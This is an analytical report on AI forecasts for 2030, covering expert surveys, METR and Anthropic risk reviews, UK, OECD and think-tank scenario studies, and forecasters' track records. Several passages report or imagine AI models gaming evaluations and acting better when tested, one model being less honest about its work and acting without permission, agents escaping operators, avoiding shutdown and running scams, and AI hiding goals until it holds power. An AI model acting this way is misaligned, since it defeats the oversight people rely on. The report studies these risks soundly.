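AI companies are already delegating much of their own work to AI. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September and speeds up the development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People can still approve what AI writes, but their approval becomes less informed as the volume grows. Suppose an engineer can carefully review 500 lines of code a day and her AI agents submit 5,000. She can read a tenth of it, skim all of it or ask another AI to review it. She is still formally in charge, but she knows much less about the product than when she wrote it herself.

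LEAP's panellists disagree about whether AI will improve the judgement people need to supervise it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring 2026 survey, 58.3% of experts expected AI to improve people's ability to make difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 36.9% of the public agreed, while 39% expected people to get worse at it. If that happens, people will be less able to check the growing number of decisions they hand over to AI.

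### The November 2026 dispute

AI leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about delegating authority to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, they argue, if AI prevents disasters better than any person can, insisting on human control leads to avoidable deaths.

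Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Leaders of rival companies objected to the idea of a handover. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Elon Musk was more fatalistic, repeating his old prediction that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors".

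Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a ruler who decides faster than a parliament still has no right to rule. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

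The comparison with self-driving cars works when people agree on the goal and can measure success. Almost everyone wants fewer crashes, and crashes are easy to count. But people disagree about how much to tax the rich or when to go to war, so no comparable statistic could prove that an AI had made the right choice. Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and making decisions reflects this, but many real cases involve both. For example, an AI system that schedules hospital operations also decides which patients wait.

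The company leaders state similar positions, and all their companies sell products that automate more and more work, so their statements are weak evidence of how much people will delegate by 2030. Legislatures, courts and elected leaders will almost certainly keep final authority, because changing that would require new laws or constitutions. Officials and managers will probably accept AI's recommendations in many more cases, often without the time or knowledge to question them.

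### Why "low risk" in 2026 may not last

There are three main reasons to believe an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: it can't, it has no tendency to try, or safeguards would stop it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses similar categories, which it calls means, motive and opportunity. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it robust against serious countermeasures. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

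Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models available up to mid-July. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic considers hidden misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely", but thinks that if it did exist, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

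METR reviewed that part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had much less confidence in the safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

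A finding of this kind becomes less reassuring as AI improves, because the low rating rests mainly on what the models of 2026 could not do. If the models of 2030 can do those things, developers will need good evidence that their models have no tendency to cause serious harm or that safeguards would stop them. METR found that evidence lacking.

Forecasters expect capabilities to keep growing. In spring 2026, the median expert on LEAP's panel gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts expected models to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the Mythos preview nearly did so in May. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving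 rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Risk could rise suddenly as well as steadily. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models' capabilities and tendencies might change abruptly as the models get larger. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automating research, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that risk.

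### What tests can and cannot show

Even thorough testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a model passes 3,000 out of 3,000 independent tests. The "rule of three", a statistical rule of thumb, gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it could fail up to about 1,000 times a day, which would still be consistent with its test results.

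That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Bengio and colleagues dispute both assumptions in the *International AI Safety Report*. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will perform in practice. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. In March, METR (2026) raised the same concern about Anthropic's alignment tests.

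The Mythos 5 incident shows why it matters whether models can recognise a safety test. Newer models behaved better when researchers examined them, but Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the evaluation. Either would explain the good test results, but only better training gives reason to expect good behaviour once the tests are over.

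Tests still catch some problems. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

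GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks alone, so alignment does not automatically improve with ability. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release for safety, though OpenAI gave up fairly little, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is weaker evidence that tests will work in 2030, because they caught a model whose faults were visible, and nobody can count the faults that tests have missed.

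Competition makes such decisions harder, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its Astra models in August over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue.

### Who checks the developers?

Outside evaluators gained better access during 2026, but developers largely set the terms. The four companies in METR's spring exercise could have withdrawn without any public announcement. METR also acknowledged that it chose which redactions to challenge partly to keep good relations with companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions.

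The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. From 15 October, six METR staff received almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and the company has no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Anthropic could still redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check that evidence themselves.

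METR has been willing to disagree with a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The auditors required by the White House accord, or government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act, could extend such checks to companies that would rather avoid them.

By 2030, evaluators will probably have more access and firmer legal rights, which would let them catch careless or dishonest safety claims. Proving that a highly capable model is aligned also requires either tests the model cannot recognise as tests or a reliable way to inspect its aims directly. Regulators may therefore have to decide whether to allow systems that are probably safe when nobody can show that they are.

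### Will the public believe it?

Specialists are more hopeful about AI than the public is. In LEAP's eighth wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The other 58% of the public did not necessarily expect harm, since respondents could also expect little effect or a mixture.

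The groups disagree most about thinking skills. About 73% of experts expect AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. Similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. Since experts share this doubt, the public's doubts can't all come from knowing less about AI.

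Polls from autumn 2026 show that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one of its sources, a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

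Someone can want slower AI progress and still expect AI to be beneficial. For example, a nurse might think that AI will eventually improve health care but that hospitals need more time to learn how to use it safely.

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Yet AI use is higher in the Global North than in the South, according to Microsoft's data. Income, internet access and the kind of work people do seem to affect use more than attitudes do, at least when comparing large regions.

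Distrust has not stopped use at work from growing in the US either. Use might have grown faster if people trusted AI more, but nobody can observe what would have happened. People use products they distrust when their employers expect it or when the products save time. Their distrust may affect which tasks they give AI. For example, they may ask a chatbot to draft an email but not let an agent manage their savings.

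Political opposition could limit AI more than personal reluctance to use it does, since even people who use chatbots every day can vote against data centres. According to Castro, a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026 found that 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs.

LEAP asked panellists what they think AI will do over the next 20 years, so their answers do not forecast public trust in 2030. A checkable forecast of trust would predict the result of a specific poll question, such as the share of US adults who tell AP-NORC in 2030 that AI is developing too fast. That share will probably still be above half, because widespread use has not made Americans positive about AI so far. Many of their worries, such as jobs and electricity bills, also have little to do with whether AI follows instructions,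 so better safety evidence alone would not settle them.

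## What combinations of these outcomes do scenario studies describe?

Most forecasters answer one question at a time, so their answers don't show which outcomes are likely to occur together, such as whether AI that spreads quickly would also be safe, and whether a few companies would control it. Scenario writers work out which combinations make sense and what could lead to them. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the UK government published on 15 June 2026, is one of the most systematic scenario studies.

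### How the UK government built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, developed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five factors that were important to the future of AI and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It described two plausible extremes for each factor in 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared every extreme with every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or contradictory. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

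In the 2026 update, the team separated job displacement from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It scored each of the resulting six factors from 1 to 5. The five scenarios are therefore a tiny selection from 15,625 (5⁶) possible combinations. The team rewrote the old scenarios, merged two about misaligned AI and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth.

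| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the full descriptions of the scenarios, although an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution.

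The distribution score combines the number of companies and countries at the frontier, the quality of open-weight models and the price of access. The security score covers human control and misuse, so it is high only if AI acts as intended and criminals do limited damage with it. A cooperation score of 5 means countries still compete but agree on shared standards.

Each scale runs from the lowest to the highest outcome that the government considers plausible for 2030. A 1 for adoption therefore still means widespread use, and a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in 2026.

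### The five futures

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data, and current model designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code but still needs people for open-ended work. Organisations restrict what AI may do on its own because of legal worries, public opposition and unreliable results. The economy gains little, and job losses mostly affect junior staff. Cyberattacks are common, but defences generally keep up.

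AI capability is the same in the Open Frontier scenario, but conflict in East Asia reduces the supply of chips. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which need less computing power and do most jobs well enough. Chinese models become the default outside the US and Europe. Criminals use open models too, and attacks outpace defences. Some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and avoid being shut down.

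In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks and finish projects that would take a person a month. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead. Laws, social expectations and scarce computing power keep people involved in most work, which gives the labour market time to adapt. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting many jobs.

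In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and an AI worker costs much less than a person. Firms automate quickly from 2029, only half of the people they replace find new jobs, and British unemployment reaches recession levels. People who lose their wages spend less, which cancels almost all the growth AI would have brought.

In Take-Off, AI automates its own development and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems. The United States' closest intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public has to wait several months more. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing to China, and they give it control of critical systems.

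### How one outcome affects another

The UK government also proposes links between the six factors. For example, open weights widen access but weaken safeguards, because users can train the model to ignore its restrictions and the developer can't monitor what they do with it on their own computers. But outsiders can also examine an open model for flaws, which makes some safety research easier.

Higher capability tends to lower the scores for distribution, security and cooperation. Few companies have the data and computing power to train the best models, safety methods usually lag behind new abilities, and governments compete harder for a technology that could decide a war. Slower progress gives followers time to catch up and makes any remaining lag less important, since a model six months behind is only slightly worse if the best models have barely improved in that time.

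The government expects safer AI to increase both adoption and job displacement, because a firm that trusts an AI agent will give it more work and need fewer people to check the results.

Cooperation on shared standards makes AI safer, and accidents can lead governments to cooperate. In the Augmented Growth scenario, dangerous incidents lead allied countries to agree on shared standards, and AI becomes reliable enough for public services to depend on it.

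These links are expert judgements, and the scenarios include exceptions. Transformation Economy scores 4 for security but only 1 for cooperation, because technical research makes AI dependable without an international agreement. Take-Off has the lowest security score even though notable developers have stopped publishing weights. Its main problem is misalignment, which closed weights do not prevent. A government that banned open models might therefore reduce misuse but still lose control of closed ones.

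### Why four in five is not 80%

Adoption scores 3 or more in four of the five scenarios, but that doesn't mean such an outcome has an 80% chance, because the scenarios weren't chosen to be equally likely. The experts voted for scenarios that differed usefully from one another, and the team later added one for balance.

This pattern would not be surprising even if the scores were random. If each of the five scenarios' adoption scores were picked at random from 1 to 5, at least four would be 3 or higher about a third of the time.

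The government expects frontier development to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, but only two of its five scenarios score below 3 for distribution. It included the Open Frontier scenario because officials should prepare for it, whether or not it is the most likely outcome.

Still, the repetition is useful for planning, because a policy that works only if adoption stays low would fail in most of the futures the government wants its departments to prepare for.

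The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against them. If Transformation Economy included a large retraining scheme, for example, officials could not use it to see what difference the scheme might make. Ministers would almost certainly respond to job losses as large as those in that scenario, so the unemployment it describes is not a forecast for Britain. Other governments do act, as when China nationalises its AI industry in Take-Off.

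### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, deal with a narrower question for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They rate AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. The paper describes four ways these abilities could develop, and how much help AI would need from people in 2030:

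| Trajectory | What AI needs from people in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Detailed prompts, background information and checks |
| Progress slows | Clearly defined tasks and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | General directions and limits, within which it works largely alone |
| Progress accelerates | Little or no help with cognitive tasks, since it can revise its own goals |

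The researchers give no probabilities and conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios. They also describe two variations on each, because AI's abilities may not improve together. In one variation on the continued progress scenario, for example, AI becomes excellent at digital work but robots lag behind.

The OECD trajectories describe how much supervision AI needs, but people may give it more or less than that. A bank could insist on approving every payment by an agent that no longer makes mistakes, while a careless firm could leave an unreliable agent unsupervised. Each trajectory could therefore come with strong or weak human control, and with safe or dangerous use.

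AI has already passed the stalled trajectory, at least in software. In that trajectory, AI in mid-2030 succeeds half the time at programming tasks that take a human expert four hours. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and by the time their paper appeared in February 2026, METR's estimate for the best models was 12 hours. Other abilities, such as handling objects in an unfamiliar room, could still stall.

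### Five futures with two endings each

The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* differ mainly in whether AI progresses quickly or gradually, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings, which finish between 2028 and 2032, apart from one epilogue that runs to 2196. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advanced AI* that they developed the scenarios by consulting experts and systematically testing combinations, much as the UK team did.

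| Scenario | Who has most control | How the two endings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Many developers and users of cheap models | Progress stops and harm stays manageable, or a breakthrough reaches an open model and outsiders remove its safeguards |
| Big AI | Five American companies | Europe builds a competitive model, or it depends on companies that threaten to leave |
| Diplomacy | Governments, through a US–China agreement | Researchers learn to detect deception by AI, or they can no longer follow its reasoning |
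| Arms race | The American and Chinese states | The two countries fight over Taiwan, or they accept an uneasy truce with outside inspectors |
| Take-off | AI systems, with people approving their decisions | AI still largely serves people, or most systems have only pretended to |

Diplomacy describes a safety measure that can hinder safety research. In late 2027, copies of an AI agent called Nova escape to rented servers and collect about $140,000, mainly through scams. The frightened public demands action, and the US and China later agree not to release more capable models. The ban makes misuse harder, but in the worse ending it also prevents researchers in other countries from studying the newest systems, so they have to test their safety methods on older models that may be too simple to hide anything.

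In the better ending, researchers develop a reliable way to detect deception. Dozens of countries then sign a treaty that requires a licence to develop advanced AI. People stay in control of AI, but a few licensed companies come to dominate the industry.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland published with colleagues in April 2025, is a detailed story rather than a set of contrasting futures. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research, and China steals one of its models. Staff then find evidence that the company's newest system is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down.

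In one ending, the committee keeps using the AI because China is close behind. The AI gains control of the economy and the armed forces, then kills almost everyone. In the other, the company replaces the AI with models whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, but the committee holds most of the power.

The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates several times. Its main milestone is now the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone in April 2026, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

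In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judged that AI was advancing at 70 to 90% of the pace in their story. They also introduced a simple forecast based on how much AI speeds up programming:

months until the milestone = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that today's speed-up (*u*) is 2, that the speed-up at the milestone (*U*) is 20, and that *u* − 1 doubles every five months (*d*). On these estimates, reaching the milestone takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts it in May 2028.

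The starting figure, how much AI speeds up work today, is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated in April that AI made them about four times as fast, while a METR study found that AI made people only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. If today's figure is 1.04 and the other estimates are right, the milestone moves to spring 2030.

In November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, titled its latest update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Since August, its forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. A treaty that delayed superintelligence would therefore not prove the forecasts wrong, and readers who expect governments to intervene would expect later dates.

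In AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls a verified deal between the two countries the least bad plan he knows of.

### What decides whether people stay in control?

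People lose control of AI for similar reasons in the UK's Take-Off scenario, the worse ending of the Centre for Future Generations' scenario of the same name, and the darker ending of *AI 2027*. AI takes over AI research, so people understand less of how each new system works. Developers see possible signs of deception but continue because they are afraid of falling behind. By the time anyone has proof of deception, the systems control too much for people to switch them off.

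Progress is also fast in the other ending of *AI 2027*, but people keep control of superintelligent AI because the company pauses in time and can read its models' reasoning. *AI 2027* therefore attributes much of the difference between its endings to whether developers can detect hidden aims in their models and can pause when they find them. Slower progress helps by giving developers more time to do both.

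Keeping AI under government rather than company control does not guarantee safety. In the Arms race scenario, both governments control their countries' AI, and the systems follow orders. But the governments automate so much of their military command that retaliation begins within seconds, and the people who gave the orders can no longer stop the war.

Some of these results follow directly from the writers' assumptions. The Centre for Future Generations lists its assumptions at the start of each scenario. One assumption in its Arms race scenario is that no country can verify what the others are doing, so the failure of a proposed pause in that scenario is not evidence that verification would fail in reality.

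The studies are also less independent than they look. Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios and was one of the UK government's outside experts. Kokotajlo and Lifland also commented on the Centre's work. When several studies describe AI that hides its aims until it has enough power, they may be drawing on the same few people's ideas.

### Which scenarios does late 2026 resemble?

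All these scenarios start from roughly the same present, so a scenario's match with today's conditions is weak evidence that it will describe 2030 correctly. Low adoption in 2026, for example, could be followed by either low or very high adoption four years later. Developments that fit one scenario and contradict another are more informative.

| Factor | Situation in late 2026 | Closest UK scenario |
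|---|---|---|
| Capability | Rapid progress | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy or Take-Off |
| Distribution | Several American companies lead, with open models months behind | Augmented Growth |
| Security | Some AI systems break out of tests, and AI-assisted attacks are rising | Between Slow Burn and Open Frontier |
| Adoption | Widespread use, but little autonomy in most firms | Slow Burn |
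| Job displacement | Little overall effect, with possible harm to young workers | Slow Burn |
| Cooperation | Rivalry, separate national rules and no binding treaty | Open Frontier |

The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario now looks wrong on capability, because progress in it has flattened by late 2026. The UK government's two slow scenarios remain possible, since progress in them slows only after 2028. But the UK government reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with 50% success rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Even if each doubling now takes seven months, AI will be able to complete tasks that take a working month (about 170 hours) by spring 2028. That would be ahead of the UK's middle scenarios, at least in software and at that modest success rate.

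Today's AI industry looks most like the one in the Augmented Growth scenario, where the US government influences leading companies without owning them. The Transformation Economy scenario would require most of today's leaders to fail or fall behind, and open models to trail by 18 months. Access to AI briefly resembled the Take-Off scenario in June 2026, when the US cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

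Security is harder to match to one scenario. AI models have attacked real computer systems without permission, as in Open Frontier, but the known cases did much less damage than the rogue systems in that scenario. The NCSC considers the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 mostly preventable, which is closer to Slow Burn. There is no evidence that a leading model has the kind of hidden plan described in Take-Off, although existing tests might not detect one.

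The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembled the Nova incident in Diplomacy, since OpenAI's models also escaped the environment their developer had put them in. The political response was much weaker than in Diplomacy, where Nova's escape leads to an American pause and an international summit. The real attack led mostly to questions from regulators and new bills. The rivalry between the US and China is also less intense than in *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues expected China to have merged its AI projects by now and see no sign that it has.

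The largest mismatch is between capability and adoption. In every UK scenario where capability scores 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. In late 2026, AI is improving rapidly, but few firms let agents work alone in most of their business. The UK government acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if law, habit or restricted access limited AI's use, but none of its five scenarios describes this combination.

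That missing scenario deserves as much attention as the other five. In it, AI in 2030 could be as capable as in Augmented Growth, with job losses as small as in Slow Burn. It might be less stable than either, because firms could suddenly start using capabilities they had left idle for years if a court ruling or a new insurance product removed the main obstacle. Workers would then face the sudden job losses of Transformation Economy, a few years later than in the UK's version.

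## How reliable are forecasts about AI in 2030?

On questions that already have answers, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Their record of predicting AI's effects on society is shorter and more mixed.

### Results from a 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about threats to humanity and progress in related technologies for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares what AI achieved with how likely each group had thought those achievements were.

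| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but this understates the chance because the outcomes are closely linked. One unexpectedly good generation of language models could beat all four forecasts at once, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four.

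The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about all new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

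Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either, so it is useful to check a panel's forecast against the trend.

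The tournament cannot show who is right about catastrophe, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

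An earlier set of forecasts also gave little reason for confidence. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto found that the forecasts had only narrowly beaten chance (*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, 2023).

### How LEAP's capability forecasts are doing

LEAP is too new to have a long record, but several of its forecasts already look too low. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of the year. METR calculates this figure by timing human experts on software tasks and giving the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that rate is 80%. A model with a three-hour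 horizon might need only minutes for a task that takes a person three hours.

The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The best models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success in February 2026, but the best horizon at 80% success was still 1.5 hours in April.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median member of the public predicted 3 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. In May, the Mythos preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast and nearly matched the other two. Developers have released stronger models since, so all three forecasts will probably be too low.

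Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months would mean one doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours by about September 2027. But in their longer-term forecast, experts gave only a 50% chance that models would reach eight hours by 2030. For AI to take until 2030, progress would have to slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years. Some experts may expect such a slowdown, for example because of chip shortages, but others may not have compared their two answers.

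The panel also underestimated AI on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast. The result is less impressive than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Before that, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems.

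Another LEAP question was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters predicted 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the test, as de Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Parity falls short of beating superforecasters, but it came well before any group expected AI to beat them.

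Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* explains why an AI system beating superforecasters on that benchmark might mean little. The human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. The organisers test several systems every two weeks, so one could eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it benefits if they stay ahead of AI, but its objections are reasonable.

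Direct contests avoid most of these problems and also show rapid progress. Wilson reports that a team of AI systems scored −20.03 against professional forecasters in the second quarter of 2025, on a scale where 0 means a tie. In summer 2026, the AI team scored −0.26.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

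| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |

AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem less than a year after the survey closed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

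LEAP's superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of the year. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

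A single event can show which of two forecasters deserves more trust, though it can't prove a probability wrong, since one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen. For example, one forecaster gives a 10% chance for 2027 and another gives 45%, about what the most optimistic tenth of the experts gave. If they seemed equally reliable beforehand, the early solution raises the chance that the second has the better judgement from 50% to about 82%, because she gave it 4.5 times the probability.

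The forecasts for 2040 are a much weaker test. An early solution favours a 95% forecast over a 60% one by only about 1.6 to 1, so the panel's 60% looks fine in hindsight and the 10% is the informative forecast.

In their written reasons, many experts who gave high forecasts cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem and roughly right about the date, though a different company solved it. Many who gave low forecasts argued that current AI could not produce deep new ideas without an entirely new design. That argument now looks wrong, at least for mathematics.

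Others gave low forecasts because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. They may have been predicting when the Clay institute would pay, so part of the panel's caution had little to do with AI. Such conditions also matter in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In mid-2026, the median date from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

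### Do forecasts about society err in the same direction?

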